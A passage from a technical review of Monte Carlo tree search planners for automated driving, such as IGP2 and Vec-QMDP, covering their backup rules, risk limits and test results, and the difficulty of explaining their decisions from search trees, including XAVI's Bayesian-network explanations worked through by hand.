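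Taking the maximum brings back the problem of lucky results that Coulom measured in Go. Suppose the ego vehicle has changed to the left lane and can now choose Continue or Change-right. The choice makes no difference, because both actions earn −0.2 if the other car turns off and −0.6 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. In one simulation, the ego vehicle chooses Continue and the other car turns off. In the next, it chooses Change-right and the other car doesn't turn off. Averaging the two results gives Change-left its correct value of −0.4. IGP2's rule gives −0.2, as though the good result came from choosing Continue.

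Haggenmiller and Olson, in *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making*, tested several backup rules on artificial trees with five actions and four levels. Plain averaging consistently beat a rule that gives each node the value of its best successor. The best-successor rule did most of its harm in the final choice of action, since almost any of the rules worked well enough for deciding what to simulate next. IGP2 uses best-successor values for its final choice, which, with few simulations, also goes against Chaslot's experience in Go. As a safeguard, IGP2 stops the simulation when the ego vehicle crashes and assigns the penalty directly to the macro action in progress, so a lucky continuation can't hide it in that simulation's update.

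With thirty simulations, the search can also miss possible futures. If the car in front has a 0.14 probability of going straight on, an action simulated ten times has a 22% chance of never being simulated with the car doing so. Its value would then be based entirely on simulations in which the car turns off.

### How IGP2 performed

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four scenes: the lane change (S1), a junction (S2), a roundabout (S3) and a merge into a queue (S4). They made 100 versions of each by shifting the starting positions by up to 10 metres and randomising the initial speeds. They compared IGP2 with three other planners. The first used the same search but considered only the most likely goal and trajectory for each vehicle. The second also searched, but with the assumption that other vehicles would keep their speed and lane. The third, a conservative planner, worked like the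 second but always gave way until all oncoming traffic with priority had passed. The table shows the average driving time in seconds.

| Planner | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, likeliest prediction only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Constant-speed prediction | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Conservative | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

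The biggest relative gain is at the junction. The ego vehicle is about to enter a road on which an approaching car has priority, and that car slows down and stops. Stopping makes sense if the driver is turning right across the oncoming lane (traffic here drives on the left) and has to let a second car pass first, but not if the driver is going straight on or turning left. Brewitt (2020) points out in a blog post that at first glance the car's right of way keeps the ego vehicle out. IGP2 predicts that the car will stay where it is for the moment, so the ego vehicle enters the road. This saves more than five and a half seconds compared with the conservative planner, and about two and a half compared with the constant-speed planner, which isn't set up to wait.

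In the merge, IGP2 can infer that a driver is letting it in partly because of a hand-written rule. When a car in the queue stops and leaves a gap, the goal generator adds "stopping here" to its list of possible goals. Stopping makes no sense for a driver heading for any of the exits, so the probability shifts to the new goal.

Goal recognition made almost no difference to driving time in the lane-change scene. Every planner changed lanes, including those that didn't infer where the other car was going, but IGP2 did so earlier. An explanation of IGP2's lane change that mentions the other car's upcoming turn therefore cites a prediction that affected when the ego vehicle changed lanes but wasn't necessary for the lane change.

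The variant that used only the most likely prediction was a little faster than full IGP2 in S3 and S4. To test the risk of ignoring the other predictions, Albrecht and colleagues changed these two scenes so that the other car slowed down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated and went straight on. The variant had a collision rate of 2–3%, always with the other car running into the ego vehicle, while full IGP2 had no collisions. This is to be expected, since full IGP2 spends some of its simulations on less likely futures. But if each test used 100 versions, as the main ones did, the difference is only two or three crashes, which could easily be chance.

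The planners also drove ten routes in each of two small simulated towns, with eight other vehicles nearby at any time. IGP2 and the conservative planner completed every route, and IGP2 was often much quicker. A planner that tried each macro action followed by Continue, without searching any deeper, completed none because it kept taking wrong turns.

All of these tests were run in a simulation that suited the method. The other cars chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 assumes drivers use, and kept their distance using the same cruise-control model. A simulated detector, used in place of detection from sensor data, gave a probability of 0.9 to the manoeuvre each car was actually performing. The results show that goal recognition helps when drivers are roughly as rational as IGP2's model assumes, but they don't show how often real drivers are that rational. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee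 and colleagues (2025) described their own road tests, with a planner that also uses machine learning, as the first they knew of for MCTS-based planning on public roads.

Albrecht and colleagues also report that they could extract intuitive explanations of IGP2's decisions. They wrote these explanations by hand in a figure caption. For the lane change, they explain that the other car's move would be irrational if it were continuing east, and that the ego vehicle changes lanes to avoid being held up. The planner provided the goal probabilities and predicted trajectories behind these explanations, but a person chose what to mention, which XAVI later automated.

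### Looking further ahead

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can choose a manoeuvre that causes trouble later. *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi, 2025) demonstrates this on a two-lane road whose left lane is about to end. The car in front is driving at 20 km/h where the limit is 50. A planner with a fixed five-second horizon pulls out to overtake, reaches the end of the left lane and gets stuck there. Near a motorway exit, the same planner overtakes and misses the exit.

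Their own planner, COR-MCTS, stays behind the slow car in both cases. It has six actions: change left, change right, accelerate, hold speed, decelerate and stop. IGP2 scores a drive only when it is over, but COR-MCTS gives every state a value between 0 and 1 for safety, comfort and obedience to the rules. It discounts these values by a factor of 0.9 per step as it passes them back towards the root, so states further ahead count for less.

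The search stops after one second or 50 nodes. With six actions, the root and the first two levels of a full tree already take up 43 nodes, so the search can go deep along only a few branches. The planner then picks the action with the largest *total* value, not the largest average. No value is negative, so extra visits can raise the total but never lower it, which brings the choice closer to the "most visits" rule. Leaving the discount aside, an action with 20 visits averaging 0.5 would beat one with 10 visits averaging 0.9.

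In Essalmi and colleagues' simulations, the median planning time was 196 milliseconds, or 114 when the planner pruned unpromising branches. Their evidence on how well the planner drives is weaker, because they present the lane-end and exit scenes as examples, without success rates over many trials, and the planner doesn't yet account for how other drivers respond to the ego vehicle. The examples show that a short horizon can lead to a plainly bad overtaking decision. A longer horizon may cause other mistakes, because forecasts get less accurate further ahead, but the examples don't show how often this happens.

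### Limiting the worst outcomes

A large collision penalty is a blunt guard against rare disasters. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, keep reward and danger apart instead. Their planner maximises the average reward subject to a limit on *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes only. At a level of 0.9, it averages the worst tenth. The score that guides the search becomes

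$$Q + b_R - \lambda\,\big(\text{CVaR} + b_C - B\big)$$

where $B$ is the remaining risk budget and $\lambda$ is the price of exceeding it. The price rises whenever the estimated CVaR is over budget and falls when it is under. Both $b_R$ and $b_C$ are bonuses for uncertainty like the one in UCB1, but they pull in opposite directions. The first makes a rarely tried action more attractive, and the second makes it look more dangerous. A second version of the planner adds a further safety margin to the CVaR, which shrinks as the search collects more data.

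In a simple motorway simulator, where a crash counts as a loss of 1, ordinary MCTS had a CVaR of 0.695. The constraint lowered it to 0.298, and the version with the extra margin lowered it to 0.236. Average reward also rose, from 0.414 to 0.763 with the constraint and 0.836 with the extra margin. This is surprising because a limit on risk can't improve on a search that already finds the highest reward, so the ordinary search must have fallen well short of it. Some of the improvement may come from including crashes in the planning at all, rather than from focusing on the worst tenth of outcomes.

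Estimating a tail also takes many simulations, since the worst tenth of ten simulations is only one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the true CVaR stays within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the limit once every node inside the tree has enough visits. For the worst tenth, a single kind of cost, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 148,000 visits to each node. Like the convergence theorem for UCT, this guarantee is of little use to a real-time planner.

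*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate budget and has the search maximise the CVaR of the reward itself. The search stores an approximate distribution of results for each action, instead of the single average an ordinary search stores. In small test problems with a tempting but risky option, these planners had better worst cases than ordinary versions of MCTS, which remained competitive on average reward. One problem is a grid of roads where the faster routes carry a small chance of a crash. The grid has no other vehicles, so it tests how the planners choose between risks but not how they drive in traffic.

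### Policies and sampled futures

Haggenmiller and Olson's planner, MCPTDM, searches over policies, which are driving rules that keep reacting to traffic, such as "stay in the left lane and accelerate, but keep your distance". It has five policies and can switch between them at several points in an eight-second simulation. An earlier method in the same family kept one policy throughout, and another allowed a single switch, but overtaking and then returning to the original lane takes two switches.

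MCPTDM also draws a policy for each nearby vehicle, so luck can distort its results as it can in IGP2. The comparison between two actions is unfair if only one of them happens to meet dangerous traffic. To reduce this unfairness, each time the search returns to a first action, it replays the already drawn traffic that led to the highest penalty and that this action hasn't yet faced. On the artificial trees, this cut the loss from wrong choices by up to about 10%, and it helped in searches of up to at least 256 simulations. The planner also assigns each penalty to the stretch of driving in which it arose, so a lucky continuation can't hide an earlier near miss.

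In more than 16,000 simulated drives per method, MCPTDM achieved a lower total cost than both earlier methods for similar computing time. Most of the gain came from keeping a better speed without reducing safety. The traffic was deliberately erratic, and crashes occurred roughly once every two hours of simulated driving across all the experiments, so the figures are useful for comparing planners but not for judging how safe they would be on a road. In one published example, the ego vehicle pulls out close in front of a car coming from behind. Haggenmiller and Olson attribute this partly to the cost function, which doesn't penalise situations that are risky only from another driver's point of view.

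*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses parallel computation to speed up this kind of search. Its planner has nine macro actions, each combining one of three paths with a sideways shift of −1, 0 or +1 metre. Each action lasts two seconds, and the planner looks eight seconds ahead. A neural network predicts the traffic, but no network guides the search. The planner samples 64 futures at the start and builds a separate tree for each after the first action. It then picks the first action with the best average over all 64. Because the trees are independent, an ordinary processor can work on many of them at once, and the planner examines more than 10,000 simulated steps in about 14 milliseconds. Predicting the traffic takes longer than the search and brings the total to 65 milliseconds.

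On the hardest set of scenes in nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, it scored 84.2 out of 100 when the other vehicles could react. An older planner of the same type scored 83.1 and needed half a second, so the newer one is much faster but drives only slightly better. Searching beyond about 14 milliseconds brought no further improvement, but in Wen and colleagues' left-turn scenario, tripling the number of simulations removed three quarters of the crashes. More computation helps while the search is still missing good plans. After that, the quality of the predictions and the reward probably matters more.

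Because the futures are split into separate trees, the planner simulates everything after the first action as if the actual future were already known. A real vehicle may remain uncertain for longer, and sometimes its best move is to creep forward and see what the other driver does. The planner can't properly value such a move because its simulations leave out the uncertainty that the move would reduce. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider the assumption a good match for driving software in which the predictor issues a fixed set of futures before planning begins. The vehicle still benefits from new observations each time it replans.

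## Why the search tree is hard to inspect

After a planner like IGP2 decides to change lanes, the tree it built is still in memory, and some researchers regard that tree as an explanation. Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, treat the finished tree as a type of explanation because every choice the search made shaped it. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call tree-based methods "naturally interpretable". MBAPPE's designers make a similar claim about their driving planner, which combines tree search with neural networks.

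An engineer who suspects that the planner never considered stopping can check the root of the search tree, but an end-to-end neural network has nothing comparable to check.

Yet Lu and colleagues also call the trees that MCTS builds "difficult to parse". Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, think that a search tree yields fairly little information, most of it hard to put into readable form. A tree can record a search and still be hard to understand. The claim that it records every simulated future is also only partly true, because a standard search keeps only visit counts and running averages. The details of individual futures are lost unless the designers log them separately.

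### Size and shape

IGP2 runs 30 simulations of up to five macro actions each, so an engineer could read through all the steps, at most 150, in a few minutes. Other searches are much larger. Vec-QMDP examines more than 10,000 simulated steps per decision. *Explainable Search* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023) describes a 20-second MCTS run on a puzzle that evaluated a single move 3,307,849 times, which would take 38 days to read at one evaluation per second.

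The trees are also lopsided. Bustin and Goldman show one from a simulated drive in which the planner could accelerate or brake (gently or hard), move left or right, or keep its speed and lane. Of 100 visits, 80 went to keeping speed and lane and two went to moving right. The longest branch follows the first option for 21 one-second steps, while the branch for moving right stops after two. In effect, the planner compared 21 seconds of keeping speed and lane with two seconds of moving right, and relied on a neural network's estimate for what came after. Moving left doesn't appear, and the tree alone doesn't show whether there was no lane on that side or the search didn't try it.

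This is efficient, but a contrastive question is often about the neglected part of the tree. In 2020, Baier and Kaisers argued for "explainable search" as a field of its own. *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (Qian, Miller and Zhao, 2025) lists three questions they identified that people naturally ask: why the program recommends an action, what it would recommend in various possible futures, and why it doesn't recommend some alternative. According to Sironi and colleagues, Baier and Kaisers also warned that a selective search may visit the rejected moves too rarely to answer the last question reliably.

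One remedy is to run extra simulations of the neglected action before answering, as Lu and colleagues' system does. This gives better evidence on whether the planner was right to reject the action, but the planner didn't have that evidence when it decided. In Bustin and Goldman's tree, a faithful answer to "Why didn't you move right?" would be that the planner simulated that move twice and the results looked poor.

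### What the numbers hide

Another of Bustin and Goldman's trees comes from a simulated motorway merge. These are the actions at its root.

| Action | Visits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 73 | 10.67 |
| Accelerate | 15 | 2.46 |
| Brake | 5 | 8.56 |
| Brake hard | 3 | 7.94 |
| Accelerate hard | 3 | 6.31 |

Accelerating has the second-highest visit count but the lowest value, so someone who ranked the actions by visit count would mistakenly conclude that the planner nearly chose to accelerate.

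The mismatch arises because the search found a bad outcome of accelerating only after several visits, which lowered the action's value but didn't remove those visits from the count. If the vehicle accelerates once and then keeps its speed for eight steps, it reaches an outcome worth −50, the worst in the tree and presumably a crash. This search adds at most one node per simulation, so it must have built the eight nodes above that outcome in earlier simulations. At least eight of the 15 visits therefore came before the search found the outcome. Some of the others may have come from the exploration bonus.

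The value dilutes the bad outcome, because each node on the way up averages in results from other futures and the search discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. One step before the −50, the value is −28.41. Four steps before it, the value is −6.90, and at the root it is 2.46, which looks mildly good. One bad outcome in 15 visits doesn't mean a 7% chance of a crash, since the vehicle could still brake before it got there. The value at the root doesn't show how bad the worst future is or how easily the vehicle could avoid it.

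IGP2 keeps only the value of the best next action, which can hide bad outcomes. If the vehicle has changed to the left lane and one of its next options scores well while the other two end in collisions, the value of changing left reflects only the good one. Sironi and colleagues also use a maximum in their puzzle explanations, recommending a move because it "has the highest maximum score of 1481". This makes sense in a puzzle, where a player who knows the best sequence can repeat it exactly, but a driver can't do this because the result also depends on what other drivers do.

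The search tree is also hard to inspect because the reward merges safety, time and comfort into one number. With the invented weights used earlier (one point per second, two per unit of angular acceleration) and −100 for a crash, very different options can get the same value.

| Option | What the simulations contain | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | 28 seconds, no angular acceleration | −28 |
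| Fast and rough | 22 seconds, three units of angular acceleration | −28 |
| Fast and risky | 20 seconds with no angular acceleration, but one drive in ten ends in a crash | −28 |

Most passengers would care a great deal which of these they got. This problem is fairly easy to fix by storing a separate average for each reward component, which adds little overhead to the search. Some of Bustin and Goldman's trees show four components beside each value.

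### A new tree every second

IGP2 replans every second and a lane change takes several seconds, so answering "Why did you change lanes?" means inspecting several trees. In the earliest tree, changing lanes may score best because the car in front is slowing down, while in a later one, continuing the change may score best only because the ego vehicle is already halfway across. Bustin and Goldman's test drives each produced between 25 and 80 trees, with about 100 nodes per tree.

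One proposal for future explanations is to compare the search trees from before and after the vehicle acts. The new tree should resemble the part of the old tree below the action the vehicle took. A large difference would mean that something unexpected had happened, and the vehicle could tell the passenger so. The researchers who proposed this did not test it.

The search can also produce different trees for the same moment, because it uses random numbers to set, for example, where the other cars are going. A *random seed* determines which numbers it draws. Even if Change-left really were better than Continue by the 0.05 in the earlier example, a search that simulated each action ten times would rank Continue higher in about 35% of runs.

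An investigator who has the seed, the software and the original inputs can usually reproduce the tree exactly. However, a single tree can't show whether the decision was so close that another seed would have reversed it. The investigator would have to rerun the search with many seeds to find out. An explanation such as "changing left was faster" would be accurate for the original run but would omit the role of chance.

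### What the search never tried

If five actions are available at each of five steps, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences. Thirty simulations can try at most 30 of them, or just under 1%. Adding one nearby car with two possible goals and two ways of reaching each gives 12,500 combinations of the ego vehicle's plan and the other car's behaviour. UCB1 steers the search towards promising sequences, so it does better than picking 30 at random. Still, when a sequence is missing from the tree, it is usually because the planner never evaluated it, not because the planner rejected it after evaluation.

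A more serious problem is that the tree can miss rare hazards. If each simulation has a 2% chance of including a dangerous move by another car, the probability that none of 30 simulations includes one is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. If only ten of those simulations try the action in question, the probability that none of the ten includes the hazard is 82%. The planner would need to run 149 simulations of that action for a 95% chance that at least one includes the hazard.

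An explanation that none of the simulated lane changes ended in a crash could therefore be true but misleading. Even if all 30 simulations had included the lane change and none had ended in a crash, we could rule out only crash risks above about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. That is a very weak guarantee for a car. Including the number of simulations would make the explanation less misleading, but few passengers would know how to interpret it.

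The tree also leaves out anything that the planner's model excludes, such as hidden pedestrians. It doesn't contain the evidence behind the planner's predictions either. It may contain 26 simulations in which the car in front turns right, but the reason for expecting the turn is in the goal-recognition program.

### Shrinking the tree

Bustin and Goldman try to make the tree smaller without losing its structure. They measure that structure with *entropy*, a quantity from information theory that is zero when all the visits go to one action and highest when the actions share them equally. For each node, they calculate

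$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a + \sum_a p_a H_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the node's visits that went to action $a$, and $H_a$ is the entropy of the branch below that action. The first sum describes the choice at the node itself, and the second adds everything further down. In the earlier example with 8, 8 and 4 visits, the first sum is 1.52 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three actions. In the tree where one action took 80 visits, it is 1.13 bits out of a possible 2.58 for six actions. The search can update these figures cheaply during the backing-up step.

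Their method then looks for branches to remove so as to maximise

$$H - \beta N \log_2 |A|$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes left, $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $\beta$ sets how heavily size counts. Trying every combination of branches would take far too long, so they compare several quicker methods that find good removals without checking everything. The table gives average results for one of the more successful methods on 250 trees from the merging scene. The weights are fractions of the largest $\beta$ they considered.

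| Weight on size | Nodes removed | Change in entropy | Removed from most-visited action's branch | Removed from runner-up's branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 64% | −29% | 85% | 15% |
| Half | 41% | −14% | 38% | 55% |
| Quarter | 35% | +4% | 33% | 33% |

At the half setting, Bustin and Goldman's method shrinks the tree by about two fifths but removes more than half of the runner-up action's branch. An engineer would often need that branch to explain why the planner chose one action over the other. A tree of about 60 nodes is also no use to a passenger. Bustin and Goldman accept this and call the reduced trees raw explanations, which another program would have to turn into sentences.

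A more serious problem is that the formula uses only visit counts and ignores rewards, so it gives the −50 outcome, visited once, no more importance than a harmless outcome visited once. The −50 outcome remains in their reduced version of the merging tree, but the formula doesn't ensure this. Another of their reduced trees contains a value of 668.6, although no value in the original exceeds 93.75. The method probably recalculated the averages incorrectly after removing branches. Whatever the cause, an engineer couldn't rely on the values in that tree.

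Bustin and Goldman also propose turning entropy into sentences. If the chosen action's branch has lower entropy than the others, the system could say that the algorithm is more confident in its future choices after this action. If the entropy is higher, it could say that the action opens up many possibilities. But a branch with very few visits tends to have low entropy because the search has barely explored it. In the tree with 80 visits to one action, every rejected action has an entropy of zero. The system would tell the passenger that the chosen action opens up many possibilities, when the difference may only be that the search visited it more often.

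Bustin and Goldman built their trees in a traffic simulator, on a curved highway and a motorway merge, but they didn't show the results to any users. Researchers have tried the other approaches below only on games.

### Finding patterns across many games

*Process mining* is a technique for working out how an organisation operates from its records. It turns a log of the order of steps in many cases into a kind of flow chart. Qian and colleagues applied it to a cut-down version of checkers with three pieces on each side. Their program combined MCTS with a short exhaustive search, and they recorded 100 games for each setting. For each turn, they logged the opponent's last move, the program's reply and the points it earned.

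Qian and colleagues measured *fitness*, which is how much of the log a flow chart can reproduce. One method of drawing the charts achieved perfect fitness in every test they report, while another method's scores ranged from 0.10 to 1.00. Perfect fitness alone is weak evidence that a chart is good, because a chart that allowed any move at any time would also achieve it. They didn't measure how many of the moves a chart allows never occurred in the log. The chart for all 100 games was extremely complex, so they based their explanations on a log of ten events.

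The log contains the moves that the program played but not the futures it simulated, so the charts show what the program tends to do, not why it chose a particular move. They could still be useful to an engineer with thousands of hours of driving logs. A chart of macro actions might show that a planner often changes lanes to the left and then immediately changes back, which would be worth investigating. The charts wouldn't help a passenger who asked about one lane change.

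### Recording more during the search

Kowalski and colleagues instead have the search record more statistics, which they use in explanations. These statistics come from the many add-ons that programmers have developed to help MCTS play better. Kowalski and colleagues' program works within Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no special knowledge of any of them.

One add-on stores the average result of each move across all simulations, whatever the position. Another does the same for pairs of consecutive moves, which shows how good a move is as a reply. In a game of Breakthrough, where players race their pieces across the board, the search chose a move with an estimated chance of winning 13 percentage points above the next best. Three other moves had clearly better overall averages, but the chosen move scored far better as a reply to the opponent's last move. In driving, the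 same statistics might show that a lane change usually scores badly but does well after another car has cut in and started to brake. IGP2 could collect these averages easily because it has few macro actions and they recur often.

A different add-on marks branches where the search has proved a win or a loss. This would carry over less well to driving, because the rules of a board game limit what the opponent can do, while a proof about traffic would hold only for the behaviour that the planner's model allows.

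The examples also show how confusing the raw statistics can be. In a game of Gomoku, or five-in-a-row, the chosen move had an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, and 95 other moves had higher estimates. The highest was 100%, presumably after a few lucky simulations. According to the generated explanation, which refers to the statistics from an add-on, the program didn't choose by this measure. It would probably help a person more to know how few simulations produced the 100% estimate.

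Add-ons can also change the decision they help to explain, because many of them influence which moves the search tries. A driving planner could avoid this by storing the extra averages without using them to guide the search. Kowalski and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept and haven't tested its explanations on users.

### What people find useful

Sironi and colleagues asked 22 people to rate nine types of explanation, from 1 to 5, for moves in SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks from a 15×15 board and larger groups earn more points. The participants were mostly experts in AI and new to the game. Some explanations gave statistics from the search, such as scores and visit counts, others described features of the board, such as group size, and the rest combined the two. Each kind could cover one move, compare it with the alternatives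 or describe a sequence of moves.

| Content | Understandable | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Search statistics | 3.48 | 2.47 |
| Features of the board | 4.06 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.70 | 3.50 |

Explanations that gave statistics about a single move rated lowest, with 2.05 for usefulness on a five-point scale. A planner that only printed a line from its tree would provide something similar. Explanations that combined statistics with board features and compared the move with its alternatives received the highest usefulness rating, 4.00. Each type of explanation appeared with a different board, so the boards may account for some of the difference, but the gap between statistics and board features is large for this scale.

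Sironi and colleagues also included a deliberately misleading explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. Users still rated it 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness, and the usefulness rating was well above the average for the search statistics. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking it. High user ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

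Another reason to be cautious about the popular explanations is that the search valued moves by the points they led to, not by features such as the number of small groups left on the board. Such a feature may well be why a move leads to more points, but the program that writes the explanation gets it from the board without checking that it affected the search.

For driving, the study suggests explaining an action by comparing it with an alternative and describing the traffic instead of visit counts. A passenger can use a reason like "The car ahead is slowing down." To give that reason faithfully, a program has to establish that the slowing car affected the simulation results, and neither the visit counts nor the values in the tree show this directly.

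## Turning a search into a Bayesian network of causes

XAVI, the explanation generator that Gyevnar and colleagues built for IGP2, is designed to identify which parts of the simulated traffic mattered to a decision. It uses a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). A small network might have one arrow from rain to a wet road and another from a wet road to a long braking distance. Once the probabilities are filled in, one can calculate how likely a long braking distance is in the rain, or how likely the road is to be wet when the braking distance is long.

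XAVI builds a new Bayesian network from what IGP2 recorded during each planning run. Many explanation methods for neural networks train a simpler model to imitate the original and explain that model instead. Gyevnar and colleagues avoid this because the imitation can distort the causes behind the original decision. XAVI also doesn't run any new simulations, so its answers can only be as good as the search's records.

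### The variables

Each simulation in the search gives one value to every variable in the network.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Values in the lane-change scene |
|---|---|---|
| $G^i$ | The goal of another vehicle $i$ | Turn right at the junction, or go straight on |
| $S^i$ | The trajectory of that vehicle | One of the predicted routes to its goal |
| $\Omega_d$ | The ego vehicle's macro action at step $d$ | Change-left, Continue, Exit-right or empty |
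| $R_c$ | A reward component, such as time to goal | A number or empty |
| $O_k$ | An outcome, such as a collision | Yes or no |

"Empty" counts as a value. If a simulation ends after two macro actions, the third is empty. If it ends in a crash, the time to goal is empty, because IGP2 then gives only the collision penalty.

XAVI adds the outcomes. IGP2 only produces rewards, but a passenger wants to know how a drive would have ended, so XAVI sorts the endings into four types: *done* (the vehicle reached its goal), *collision*, *termination* (the simulation ran out of steps first) and *dead* (anything else). It determines the type by checking which reward components have a value. A simulation counts as done if time, jerk, angular acceleration and curvature all have values.

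### The factorisation

A Bayesian network breaks one large probability distribution into a product of smaller ones. XAVI's product, with $s_{1:t}$ for the driving observed so far, is

$$p(G,S,\Omega,R,O \mid s_{1:t}) = \prod_i p(G^i \mid s^i_{1:t})\,p(S^i \mid G^i)\;\prod_d p(\Omega_d \mid \Omega_{1:d-1}, S)\;\prod_c p(R_c \mid \Omega)\;\prod_k p(O_k \mid R)$$

The first product covers the other vehicles, which XAVI treats as independent of one another. XAVI takes the probability of each vehicle's goal, and of its trajectory given that goal, directly from IGP2's goal recognition.

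The second product covers the ego vehicle's plan. The probability of a macro action depends on the macro actions before it and on the other vehicles' trajectories. XAVI estimates it by dividing the number of times the search selected the action at a node by the number of visits to that node. If the search went through a node 20 times and chose Continue there five times, the probability of Continue is 0.25.

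The third product gives each reward component a normal distribution. Its mean and variance come from the component's values in the simulations that followed the same macro actions. The last product needs no estimation, since the components determine the outcome.

The tables of action probabilities could grow exponentially with depth. Five possible actions at each of four steps would give 625 sequences. But IGP2's trees are shallow and most sequences never occur, so XAVI calculates probabilities as it needs them instead of storing them all.

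### Three calculations

XAVI compares the *factual* plan $\omega_F$, which IGP2 chose, with a *counterfactual* plan $\omega_{CF}$ from the passenger's question. The factual plan is a full sequence of macro actions. The counterfactual plan can be incomplete, since a passenger who asks "Why didn't you go straight?" names only one action.

The outcome of the alternative is

$$p(O \mid \omega_{CF})$$

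which gives the probability that the vehicle would have reached its goal, crashed or run out of steps.

To find what the alternative would have changed, XAVI subtracts its expected reward components from those of the chosen plan:

$$\Delta R = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega_F] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega_{CF}]$$

It then sorts the components by the size of the difference, ignoring the sign. The largest becomes the first effect in the sentence.

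The remaining calculation looks for the other vehicles that mattered. XAVI takes the overall distribution of the ego vehicle's macro actions and compares it with the distribution in simulations where vehicle $i$ had a particular goal $g$ and trajectory $s$. The measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D^i_{g,s} = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,\log_2\frac{p(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid g,s)}$$

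If a vehicle's divergence is the same for all its goals and trajectories, XAVI ignores the vehicle. Otherwise it sorts the divergences from smallest to largest, even though one would expect an important vehicle to make a large difference. Gyevnar and colleagues reason that the overall distribution already reflects the best plan given everyone's likely behaviour, so the plan was based on the trajectory that changes that distribution least.

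### Writing the sentence

XAVI generates its explanations with a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words or further placeholders. The main rule has the form "if [action] then [effects] because [causes]". Other rules expand each effect into "with higher" or "with lower" and the name of a reward component, and join multiple causes with "and". Probabilities become adverbs. In one of the paper's examples, 0.75 becomes "likely" and 0.6 becomes "probably".

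A final step replaces clumsy phrases, for example changing "with higher time to goal" to "slower". The sentence leaves out what the vehicle did, on the assumption that the passenger saw it.

The grammar can only mention cars and reasons that are in its input, whereas a language model might make some up. But XAVI calculates the lists of effects and causes separately, and the grammar rule joins them with "because" without checking whether they belong together.

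### The lane change by hand

In this invented example, IGP2 has run 30 simulations of the lane-change scene and chosen Change-left. The car in front turned right in 26 of the simulations and went straight in the other four.

| First macro action | Simulations | Other car turns / goes straight | Reached the goal | Crashed | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change-left | 12 | 11 / 1 | 12 | 0 | 6.0 s |
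| Continue | 11 | 9 / 2 | 8 | 3 | 9.0 s |
| Exit-right | 7 | 6 / 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The passenger asks why the vehicle didn't go straight, so the counterfactual is Continue. To keep the arithmetic short, the first macro action stands for the whole plan in both the actual and counterfactual cases.

Eight of the 11 Continue simulations reached the goal and three crashed, so the most likely outcome is "done", with a probability of 0.73.

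The effect is a three-second difference in time to goal. The formula subtracts the alternative's value from the chosen plan's. With times in plain seconds, 6.0 − 9.0 is −3.0, and the grammar would generate "lower time to goal" for going straight, which is false. The sentence is correct only if time counts as a reward, so that six seconds is −6.0 and nine seconds is −9.0. The difference is then +3.0, and the grammar generates "higher time to goal".

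The overall shares of the three actions are 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23. In the 26 simulations where the other car turned right, the shares are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, a divergence of 0.002 bits from the overall shares. In the four where it went straight, they are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, a divergence of 0.084 bits. The right turn has the smaller divergence, so it ranks first as a cause. If each goal has one predicted trajectory, the right turn's probability is about 0.87.

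The grammar expresses both 0.73 and 0.87 as "likely". It produces a sentence to the effect that, if the ego vehicle had gone straight, it would have "likely reached the goal slower" because the car in front "likely exits right".

This answer is sensible and close to those XAVI produced for the scene, but it omits that going straight ended in a crash in three of 11 simulations. XAVI passes only the most likely outcome to the grammar, and the crashed drives have no time to goal, so they are also left out of the nine-second average. The only sign of them is the word "likely", which a passenger would hardly take as a warning of a 27% chance of a crash.

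### What the evaluation covered

Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI on two of IGP2's four scenes, the lane change (S1) and the junction (S2), in the driving simulator CARLA. They ran each scene ten times, moving the vehicles' starting points within a 10-metre range and choosing their speeds at random between 5 and 10 metres per second. They compared XAVI's sentences with the explanations that Albrecht and colleagues had written by hand for the same scenes.

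For the lane change, the sentences with one effect and one cause captured the main point, that the ego vehicle would have got stuck behind a car about to turn off. Asking for more effects added "with more jerk" and "with less angular acceleration". Asking for a second cause added "vehicle 2 exits right", although the handwritten explanation doesn't mention a second vehicle.

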